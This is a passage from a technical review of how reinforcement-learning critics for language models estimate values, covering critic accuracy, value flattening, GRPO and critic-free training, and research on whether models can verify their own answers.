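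For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In training on maths or code, the reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the model will go on to complete it correctly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual critic as an extra output attached to the language model, though it can also be a separate network of the same size. The standard training method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. In a common setting, the advantage estimate for each token is simply

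advantage estimate = final reward − V(text so far)

The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the final reward.

On average, errors in V don't push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent in the running example takes A 80% of the time and B 20%. To estimate how much it would gain by taking A more often, it subtracts a baseline from the reward after each attempt, then multiplies the result by 1/0.8 if it took A or by −1/0.2 if it took B.

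| Baseline subtracted | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | 0.10 | 3.9 |
| 0.40 (0.28 too low) | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.68 (the true state value) | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The average is the true gap between A and B whatever the baseline, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. Any increase for A is a decrease for B, so the baseline's contributions cancel. The baseline does change the noise. The correct baseline reduces the variance by more than half, and one that is off by 0.28 still achieves almost 90% of that reduction. A critic can therefore be quite inaccurate and still provide most of the reduction in variance that an accurate one would.

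The critic's errors cancel exactly only on average. Li, Yan and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) that some error can remain in any one batch of data. PPO also makes several updates from the same batch, and the critic's errors can affect which updates are blocked by PPO's limit on policy changes. So a bad critic can still slow or distort learning.

### Checking a critic against rollouts

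Rollouts are well suited to checking language models' critics. A researcher can feed a partial answer back to the model, have it write many completions, and count how many are correct. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used 256 completions for each state, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. Li and colleagues used between 128 and 256, stopping early once the 95% confidence interval was narrow enough. Checking many states this way takes a lot of compute. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 5.9 million completions to compare two critics.

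Checks that need less computation can be misleading. A critic may fit its training targets well even though the targets are wrong. For a similar reason, how closely its estimates satisfy the Bellman equation is a poor guide to their accuracy. Another common check is explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's estimates account for. A critic can score well on this by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it gives every step of a solution the same value.

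### Early findings in games and simulated robots

Researchers found large errors in the value estimates of deep reinforcement learners soon after the field's first successes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) examined DQN, an Atari agent that chooses actions by comparing their learned values. The paper compared the values DQN predicted with the rewards its trained policies collected when run. The predictions were too high in all 49 games tested, though by very different amounts.

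Q-learning overestimates values because each update uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is biased upward. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The errors average 0, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.82. The update passes this excess back to the previous state, where taking the highest estimate again adds more bias.

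Double DQN reduces overestimation by using the current network to pick the best action in the next state and an older copy of the network to evaluate it. When one network overestimates an action, the other is less likely to overestimate it by as much. This brought the estimates much closer to the true values and usually improved play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, two games with extreme overestimation, DQN's scores dropped just as its estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. In Centipede, however, the score fell from 63% to 21% with Double DQN.

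In the median game, the original DQN scored nearly as well as the human tester, even though it overestimated values in every game. In Pong, it played optimally while slightly overestimating its future rewards. Adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change their ranking, so van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the harm from overestimation to errors that differ between actions and states.

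Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found a similar gap in agents with a separate policy and critic. They trained simulated robots to walk and hop, then tested the critic on data it had not trained on. The critic predicted the kind of target used in its training with little error, but on the walking task its estimates differed from the returns the agent actually received by about 50%. It could match its targets closely without matching the returns because each target was its previous estimate plus a correction computed partly from other estimates.

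The agents kept improving anyway, and even this critic helped. Agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A much more accurate value function, fitted to five million steps of experience, made the updates considerably less noisy still. At the usual batch size, the direction of the updates correlated only weakly, and sometimes not at all, with the direction that would have increased reward most. A policy can evidently improve through many small changes that are only slightly better than random, so its success is weak evidence that any one of the estimates behind them was right.

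### Near chance at comparing steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critics used to train language models are more accurate. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is good by the usual standard. But the larger model's critic did much worse when its estimates were compared with the values from 256 completions. The share of estimates within 0.05 of those values started low and reached only about 65% by the end of training. The critic often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones.

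Their next test measured more directly how well the critic judges actions. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked how often the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest true value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

Picking the best step is hard partly because most steps barely affect the chance of success, so the five options are often nearly tied. Still, when Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated each value by averaging nine rollouts, they picked the best step with high accuracy throughout training. These estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time. This suggests that most of the partial solutions were almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, because an average of nine rollouts lands that close only about a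 quarter of the time when the true value is 0.45. The critic's 65% therefore probably includes many easy cases.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the outcome should be easier to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorises how solutions begin and can't generalise to later steps, which vary much more.

### Value flattening

Li and colleagues identified a more specific fault, which they call value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight language model, on maths problems and tracked the true value through individual answers. The true value often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's estimates stayed almost level and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. This happened throughout training, in both correct and incorrect answers. The critic learned to distinguish answers that would succeed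 from those that would fail, but its estimates lost their variation within each answer as training went on.

They trace this partly to the critic's loss. The final reward R is the training target at every token, so the average squared error over an answer with T tokens splits into two parts:

(1/T) × Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) × Σ(v_t − v̄)²

v_t is the critic's estimate at token t, and v̄ is the average of its estimates over the answer. The first part of the loss measures how far the average is from the outcome. The second part is the variance of the estimates, so it penalises any change from one token to the next. Suppose an answer succeeds and the critic's estimates at four points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The loss is 0.26, with 0.16 from the average and 0.10 from the variance. A critic that predicted 0.6 throughout would have a loss of 0.16.

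However, this penalty alone can't explain the flattening, because the true values still give the lowest loss across many answers. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5, and then a decisive step takes it to 0.9 in half of the answers and to 0.1 in the rest. A critic that predicts 0.5 at both points has an average loss of 0.25. A critic that predicts the true values has a variance penalty of 0.04, but its average prediction is closer to the outcome often enough that its total loss is 0.17. The penalty favors flat estimates only if the critic can't reliably distinguish good steps from bad ones, since changing its estimate then adds more to the loss than it removes.

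The second cause that Li and colleagues propose helps explain why a critic might fail to tell them apart. Successive states in an answer differ by one token, and the critic's internal representations of them are almost identical, so an update for one token has nearly the same effect as an update for the next. An answer of several thousand tokens therefore amounts to one outcome repeated many times, rather than thousands of separate training examples, and each repetition pushes neighbouring estimates in the same direction.

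To test whether flattening is specific to language, they used FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. But they kept the training settings fixed, so the agent also had less experience of each square on a larger grid. The experiment shows that flattening can occur outside language, but not whether the larger state space or too little training caused it.

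The proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. The critic still gives an estimate at every token. This reduced the error in its estimates of changes in value within an answer, measured against rollouts, by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The policy performed best with three to eight training points, and with 16 or 64 it performed about as well as with the standard method.

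The spacing of the points mattered more than their number. The model scored 45.6% in maths with the fixed positions, 37.6% with the standard critic, and 36.6% with three points at random positions. Random points also reduce the variance penalty, so this result favours the explanation based on repeated updates, or perhaps some other benefit of always covering the later part of an answer.

### Changes in the wrong direction

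Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the value-flattening study, examined whether a critic's estimates move in the same direction as the model's chance of success. In one answer, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly concluded that x = 0 is the only solution. Its chance of success, estimated from rollouts, fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

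Each token's advantage estimate is the final reward minus the critic's value. The final reward is the same for the whole answer, so differences in credit between two points in an answer come entirely from the critic. If the critic's value rises instead of falling after a step that ruined the answer, that step gets more credit than what follows it.

Such mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues took answers from a model with 8 billion parameters and used rollouts to measure the true value at nine points in each, a tenth of the answer apart. They left out intervals where the value didn't change. On the remaining intervals, the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the true value 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Random guessing would do as well. Meanwhile, the policy the critic was helping to train solved more and more problems.

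Their alternative critic uses the fact that, for success-or-failure rewards, changes in value add up when one expresses them in log-odds. If p is the chance of success, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). By Bayes' rule,

new log-odds = old log-odds + log( P(token | success) / P(token | failure) )

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 and the model then writes a token that is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so the chance of success becomes 0.75. While a standard critic estimates each value separately, the new critic outputs a change in log-odds at each token, adds up the changes so far and converts the total into a probability.

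Wang and colleagues tested this design on its own by keeping the policy fixed and training both kinds of critic with the same loss. The new critic got the direction of changes right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the standard one. On changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. In complete training runs, the new critic's lead reached 4 to 7 points. The redesign helps, but even the better critic would be almost useless for telling whether a particular passage had improved an answer.

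They also report that the new critic gets the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 points more often. This measure reveals little about how accurately the critic values individual steps, because any value between 0 and 1 gives a successful answer a positive advantage and a failed one a negative advantage. The critic's estimate affects the sign only if it falls outside that range, which the new design prevents. The two critics also evaluated answers from different policies.

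In the maths answers examined in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the critic's value fell when the model noticed a contradiction, rather than earlier, when it made the error. The value rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had led there. The paper illustrates this with two answers and gives no measurements.

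Wu and colleagues say the delay arises because the critic estimates the chance of a correct final answer, not whether the current step is correct. This may explain part of the delay, because a mistake barely lowers that chance if the model usually catches its mistakes. But when an error usually leads to a wrong answer, an accurate estimate should fall as soon as the error is made, as the true value did in the sin²x example. A critic whose estimate falls only when the contradiction appears is detecting signs of an error in the text rather than the mathematical error itself.

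The same critic was good at judging finished answers. Wu and colleagues used its value at the last token as the probability that the whole answer was correct. On 100 very hard maths problems, these probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 6 percentage points on a standard measure of calibration, and the critic rated a correct answer above an incorrect one 88% of the time. On factual questions, which were outside its training, the calibration error rose to 67 points. Critics trained on final outcomes can thus predict those outcomes accurately, within their subject, without being able to identify which steps produced them.

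### Learning with no critic

Since critics contribute so little information about individual steps, one can ask whether a policy needs one at all. Many language models now learn without. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

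If six of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the mistakes in a correct answer and the good steps in an incorrect one. Over many answers, steps that occur more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones still become more likely. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

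GRPO's results are at least as good as those of ordinary PPO. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on maths with both methods. The models' average scores were 45.2% and 48.3% with GRPO, and 43.5% and 47.9% with PPO. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) says that language models often don't need a learned critic and that leaving it out saves a lot of memory, though PPO remains the dominant choice for training agents.

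Outside language tasks, critics seem harder to do without. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026), a large comparison of design choices, found that for two common types of policy, removing the critic's contribution tended to lower performance or make it more variable. Language models have the advantage that they can attempt the same question as often as needed and are already fairly capable when reinforcement learning begins, so a group of attempts often contains both successes and failures.

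### Whether learning needs value

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that methods like these depend on value even though no network stores it. They were answering researchers who prefer to model animal behaviour with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, on the grounds that such models do without values. Fox and Loewenstein reply that the update rule contains them. According to the policy-gradient theorem, the direction that improves a policy fastest is the average of

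Q(s, a) × (direction that makes action a more likely in state s)

over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. An agent without a critic still needs something in place of Q. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, uses the return that followed the action, which is an estimate of Q from a single rollout. The immediate reward won't do, except in problems with only one step. A chess player who learned from immediate rewards would never discover a winning queen sacrifice.

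Fox and Loewenstein call these estimates volatile, because the agent uses them for one update and doesn't keep them. They also call the policy in Q-learning volatile, because the agent derives it from its action values whenever it has to act. In their view, value comes from the goal of maximising expected return, so changing the algorithm can't remove it.

They are right about learning, but this doesn't show that a trained agent knows how good its actions are. In the running example, a success after C counts as an estimate of 1 for an action worth 0.10. Learning works because such errors average out over many updates, but the agent keeps only the changes to its action probabilities, which generally don't determine the values. In the GRPO example, the group's average of 0.75 is a reasonable estimate of the model's chance on that question, but the method discards it after the update. Learning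 therefore needs evidence about values, and someone could save that evidence to train a critic, but the agent itself can still end up without usable values.

### Whether the policy knows more than its critic

The critic is one learner with its own output and training target, so even if it estimates values poorly, the policy might still contain accurate information about them. This is the main objection to drawing conclusions about an agent from its critic, and some evidence supports it.

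Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tried to estimate values from the policy's hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads and writes. They trained a probe, a linear regression, to predict how often the model would answer a given question correctly. Its inputs were the hidden states from the end of the question and the end of the model's reasoning, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. Its training target was the average reward of the model's other answers to the same question, so it couldn't succeed just by predicting whether the answer it was given was correct.

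On new questions, the probe was as accurate as a separate critic the size of the policy, and often more accurate. This held for models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters and for questions in maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. Choi and colleagues then used the probe in place of a critic during training and got better policies than with a leading GRPO-type method. They sampled two answers per question and predicted the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other, so that the baseline was independent of the answer it was compared with.

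So a policy's hidden states can contain a good estimate of its chance of success on a question. But the probe had an advantage over the critic, since it used a complete answer while the critic had only the question. The probe also gives a single value per question, and ordinary critics already tell easy questions from hard ones fairly well. The experiment doesn't test whether the hidden states show which step ruined an answer. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning put the information there, because the model may have learned to recognise hard questions when it first trained on text.

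The way critics are initialized weakens the objection somewhat. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that a language model's critic usually starts as a copy of the model it will evaluate, with the output that predicts tokens replaced by a new one. The critic therefore starts with the same internal information about each step. If the values were easy to extract from that information, one would expect the critic to learn them during training.

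However, the critic's training may be at fault. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of the policy and the critic, and found that the critic's varied much less from token to token. Training the critic at only a few points made its hidden states more varied and its estimates more accurate, without giving it any new information. So at least part of the failure comes from the training method.

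An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that some of the necessary knowledge may be missing as well. Before their critic evaluates an answer, it is given other answers to the same question, labelled correct or incorrect. If all of the model's attempts failed, it is also given the correct final answer. The model's true chance of success depends only on the question and the text so far, so this extra information doesn't change that chance but makes it easier to estimate. Throughout training, and for both models, this critic had higher explained variance and lower error on its training targets than standard critics. Part of this gain may come from the labels, which indicate how hard the question is for the model, so the result doesn't establish that the critic became better at judging steps.

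Judging a step may require some idea of what a correct solution looks like, and a policy that solves a problem only occasionally may not have that idea until it reaches a solution. A probe could test this by predicting the true value at several points within each answer, using the model's hidden states taken from before and after reinforcement learning. This would be similar to the frozen-layer experiment suggested for chess networks.

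### When better critics produce better policies

Policies trained with more accurate critics do tend to perform better. Three of the 2026 studies kept PPO's policy update and improved the critic. The scores below are averages over several maths tests, which differ between the studies.

| Change to the critic | Model | Standard PPO | PPO with the changed critic | GRPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
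| Trained at a few points per answer | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 45.6% | 39.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Trained at a few points per answer | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 50.5% | 47.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Adds up changes in log-odds | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 41.6% | 35.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Adds up changes in log-odds | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 45.9% | 38.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Reads other answers to the question | Qwen3-4B | 43.5% | 50.3% | 45.2% | Liang and colleagues |
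| Reads other answers to the question | Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 51.6% | 48.3% | Liang and colleagues |

GRPO beats standard PPO in five of the six rows but does worse than the improved critics in all six. This suggests that methods without a critic look good partly because the usual critics are poor.

Changing the critic produced the gains, but more accurate values may not explain all of them. In the controlled test by Wang and colleagues, the new critic was only 2 points better at judging the direction of changes, which seems small next to the 8.4-point gain in the policy's score. The new critic's estimates were also closer to the true values overall and were confined to the range from 0 to 1, and either difference could have made training more stable. In the study by Li and colleagues, the extra training point near the end of long answers reduced the share of repetitive output from 18.3% to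 1.1%, which has little to do with judging steps.

Experiments that vary the accuracy of the value estimates by degrees give clearer evidence. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with value estimates from rollouts during training (VinePPO). The policy's final accuracy rose as they went from one to three to nine rollouts per step. With nine, the 7-billion-parameter model matched standard PPO's best result in 2.8 times fewer updates. Each update took up to twice as long, but the total time was still about a third shorter. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports the same pattern in small artificial environments. The policy became better when the critic got more training steps between policy updates, and it converged quickly with an exact critic.

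Accurate value estimates speed up learning and often improve the result, but a policy can improve greatly without them. In the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 18.0% of the maths problems before reinforcement learning and 37.6% after training with the standard critic, whose estimates barely changed within an answer.

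## Whether language models that produce good answers can judge answers

A language model can judge answers without a critic when someone shows it a question and a finished answer and asks whether the answer is correct. Researchers call this verification, or self-verification if the model wrote the answer. On the by-product reading, a model trained only to answer well should also get better at verification.

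### Why checking seems easier than producing

Many researchers expect models to be better at verifying answers than at producing them, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. The usual argument for it comes from complexity theory. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points only requires confirming that it includes each point once and that its 20 steps follow existing connections. Finding one may require searching among about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Some methods avoid trying them all, but the worst-case time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of points.

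The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains problems it can solve quickly. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are far easier to check than to find.

Even if answers are easier to check than to produce, a trained network doesn't necessarily carry out the check. Many questions also have no quick check. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't confirm that it is Canberra. Action values usually have no quick check either, since there is no short proof that a chess move wins 60% of the time.

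If a question has only one correct answer, a model can check an answer by solving the question again and comparing. How well this works depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. If it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and always gives the same wrong answer to a question when it gets it wrong, a second attempt confirms 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 84% of the confirmed answers are then correct. But if it always gets the same 70% of questions right and always makes the same mistakes on the rest, a second attempt confirms every answer, and only 70% of the confirmed answers are correct.

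### Scores that reward approving everything

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and approves all its own answers judges 90% of them correctly but catches none of its mistakes. The table compares it with a judge that can discriminate between correct and wrong answers, using 900 of the former and 100 of the latter.

| Judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Approved answers that are correct |
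|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Discriminates | 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% | 97.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two percentages. The discriminating judge has slightly lower ordinary accuracy, but keeping only the answers it approves would reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.4%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this benefit as verifier gain, the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Verifier gain is 7.6 percentage points for the discriminating judge and 0 for the other.

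Ordinary accuracy can also rise during training even if the model's judgement doesn't improve. If a model always approves its own answers, and the share that are correct goes from 60% to 90%, its accuracy as a judge of those answers also goes from 60% to 90%.

### Training on answers and training on judgements

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested directly whether learning to answer improves judging. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on the same maths problems, using GRPO for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one copy for answering correctly and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right.

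At each step of the judgement training, the current model answered a batch of questions, and a program marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference solution. The researchers discarded questions that the model never got right, then selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from a variety of questions. A copy that approved every answer would therefore have earned only half the available reward.

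They then had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Accuracy as a judge before training | After answer training | After judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at answering doesn't make a model better at verifying its own answers. The smallest model's results fit this conclusion, including a graph of how well it judged its own answers during training. But the effect varies with model size. Answer training made the middle model a worse judge, yet it improved the largest model's judgement almost as much as judgement training did. With only three sizes and no steady trend, there is little basis for predicting what would happen in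 much larger models.

The scores are also plain accuracies, and the paper doesn't report what share of the solutions were correct. If 70% were correct, a judge that approved every solution would score 70%, which is higher than any score in the table.

Another problem is that answer training barely improved the smallest model's answers. Its score, based on the most common of several answers to each question, rose from 52.2% to 54.2% on one test and from 22.4% to 23.4% on another. Because the model learned so little about answering, its results are weak evidence about whether learning to answer improves judging.

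Another experiment with the smallest model gives better evidence of the asymmetry, because a copy couldn't raise its score by approving every answer. The researchers chose each final answer by combining the majority vote with the copy's judgements of its own answers. This raised the score of the copy trained on judgements by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four tests and left the fourth unchanged. It lowered the score of the copy trained on answers by 1.2 and 2.2 points on two tests and barely changed the others.

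Judgement training did carry over to answering. Averaged over six maths tests, the copies trained on judgements scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained on answers. The two kinds of training led to similar averages, but Chen and colleagues give no such averages for the untrained models, so we can't tell from these results how much either kind added. Some individual tests had large differences. On one competition, the largest model scored 18.1% after answer training and 11.7% after judgement training.

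The copies trained on judgements also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Chen and colleagues think these copies detect their errors sooner and make fewer pointless checks. They support this with an experiment in which models continued partial solutions containing planted mistakes. The copy trained on judgements reached the right answer more often than the original model or the copy trained on answers.

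The asymmetry may arise because judging a maths answer usually requires working out the solution, so judgement training includes practice at answering, while answer training need not include practice at judging. Alternating between the two kinds of training produced better answers than answer training alone at all three model sizes, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

A model trained on answers can end up able to check candidate answers when solving the problem involves checking them. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They could stop the model from verifying its attempts by disabling as few as three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The check is simple because it only has to compare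 a result with the target. They also found similar components in the base model, so training may have used an existing ability rather than created a new one.

### Why better solvers gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues studied verification in 37 models on nine tasks, including logic puzzles, maths and factual questions. The models reasoned in writing before judging each solution, whether their own or another model's. Verification gave the smallest gains when models judged their own solutions, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. Better solvers were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

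The study compared two generations of Qwen models before and after post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Post-training raised the two generations' average accuracy at solving problems by 8.2 and 35.4 points. It also made the models much better at verifying answers from other model families. But they became more likely to approve their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification.

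This makes sense if a better solver has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, since the wrong answers that remain are the ones most likely to pass another check. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

Verifier gain also has a ceiling. If 95% of a model's answers are correct, even perfect verification can add only 5 percentage points, so a small gain doesn't by itself show poor judgement. But the ceiling doesn't explain why better solvers approved a larger share of their wrong answers.

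Verification helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths, and least on questions that need specialist or everyday knowledge. This broadly fits the argument from complexity theory that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The product of two matrices can also be checked quickly, although Lu and colleagues write that there is no shortcut. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector is much faster than recomputing a large product, and it exposes most errors. The argument's weak point is that a model benefits from such a check only if it has learned to use it.

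The gap between a model's ability to generate correct answers and its ability to verify them can shrink without any change in its judgement. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer each maths question in turn, with each model seeing the earlier answers. They treated the last answer as a reference and trained the models on their own answers, making larger updates to models whose answers did little to predict the reference. Although the models had no correct solutions to learn from, their average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points across three tests, and the gap shrank by 26–40%. The models may have learned to produce answers they could already recognise as correct.

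### Recognising facts before recalling them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied when a gap between producing and judging answers appears as a model learns facts. They trained eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained only statements of the facts. The tests measured whether the models could supply the missing answer, accept a true statement and reject a false one.

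All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, though in most cases the gap closed with more training. During further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

Partial knowledge can explain why models can verify answers before they can produce them. Suppose a model has narrowed the cure for a disease to 10 of 100 drugs. If it names one of the ten at random, it is right 10% of the time. If it approves any of the ten and rejects the rest, it accepts the right drug and rejects 91% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 95%. But if it judges its own answers, it approves all of them, because they all come from the same ten drugs. Models can therefore verify facts well when someone else supplies the candidates and still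 gain little from checking their own answers to factual questions.

The size of the gap depends on the wrong answers in the test, because "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models switched to producing the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old ones. The training text contained no statement that the old facts were no longer true.

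The researchers found a similar sequence in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked the models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least coverage online. They could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most.

An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), proposed almost the opposite, that models can produce expert-like outputs without understanding them. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% when they were subtly wrong.

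Both findings can be true, because the 2023 study compared models with people, while Davidson and colleagues compared each model's two abilities with each other. A model can be better at verifying answers than at producing them and still be worse than people at verifying. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far behind current models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Probabilities as judgements

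The probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens can also provide a judgement, without anyone asking the model for a verdict. The model is a policy, and if those probabilities follow the exponential rule, they contain differences in action values. *From r to Q* (2024) interprets language models this way, treating the scores for possible next tokens as action values.

The paper proves that for text, reward functions and tables of optimal action values match one to one, so any language model's scores are correct action values for some reward. But as with the invented value tables earlier, that reward may be unrelated to giving correct answers.

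The simplest way to use a model's probabilities as judgements is to rank answers by how likely the model is to write them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models trained with human preferences, measuring how often a model gave the higher probability to the answer people preferred in a pair. On one dataset, four models did so only 40–42% of the time.

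Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, but people often prefer them. After an adjustment for length, the models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly, still close to guessing. Models that optimised their training objective perfectly would typically have ranked 73–98% correctly with the same adjustment.

Even perfect training wouldn't always correct the ranking, because it keeps the model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before the preference training. For two answers to the same question, perfect training gives

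new probability ratio = reference ratio × (share who prefer the first / share who prefer the second)^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. With β = 0.1 and 70% of people preferring the first answer, the ratio rises about 4,800-fold. If the reference model made the second answer 10,000 times as likely, it would still be about twice as likely after training. Such large ratios are plausible for long answers, since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

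In practice, training rarely reversed a wrong ranking. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges preferred a model's answers rose together at first. As training took the model further from its reference model, the two measures diverged, and the model's answers could improve while its rankings of other answers got worse.

### Implicit reward models

Another method scores an answer by how much training changed its probability:

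implicit reward = β × log(current probability / reference probability)

Suppose training raised one answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.004 and lowered another's from 0.02 to 0.01. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.07. The first answer has the higher implicit reward, although the model is still more likely to write the second. A model that ranks answers poorly by probability may therefore still rank them well by implicit reward.

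Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this method with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the model's hidden state at the end of the answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same data and loss.

The implicit model might have performed worse because it had to learn to generate good answers in order to recognise them. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to give Hamiltonian cycles a higher implicit reward than other orderings of the points. It chose correctly in 99.3% of pairs from new graphs, slightly more often than the explicit model. But it failed to generate a Hamiltonian cycle for any graph, including those it was trained on.

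A model can judge solutions almost perfectly while almost never producing one, because the implicit reward depends on how much training changes an answer's probability rather than on how high that probability is. Suppose the valid cycles for a graph together start with a probability of 10^−12. If training triples the probability of each one and barely changes the probabilities of invalid routes, every valid cycle scores higher than every invalid route. The model would still need about 300 billion attempts, on average, to produce a valid cycle.

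Razin and colleagues trace the implicit model's weakness to its reliance on exact wording. They trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four wordings of each answer. Both models ranked the original wordings perfectly. When they paraphrased the answers, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit model got only about 2% right.

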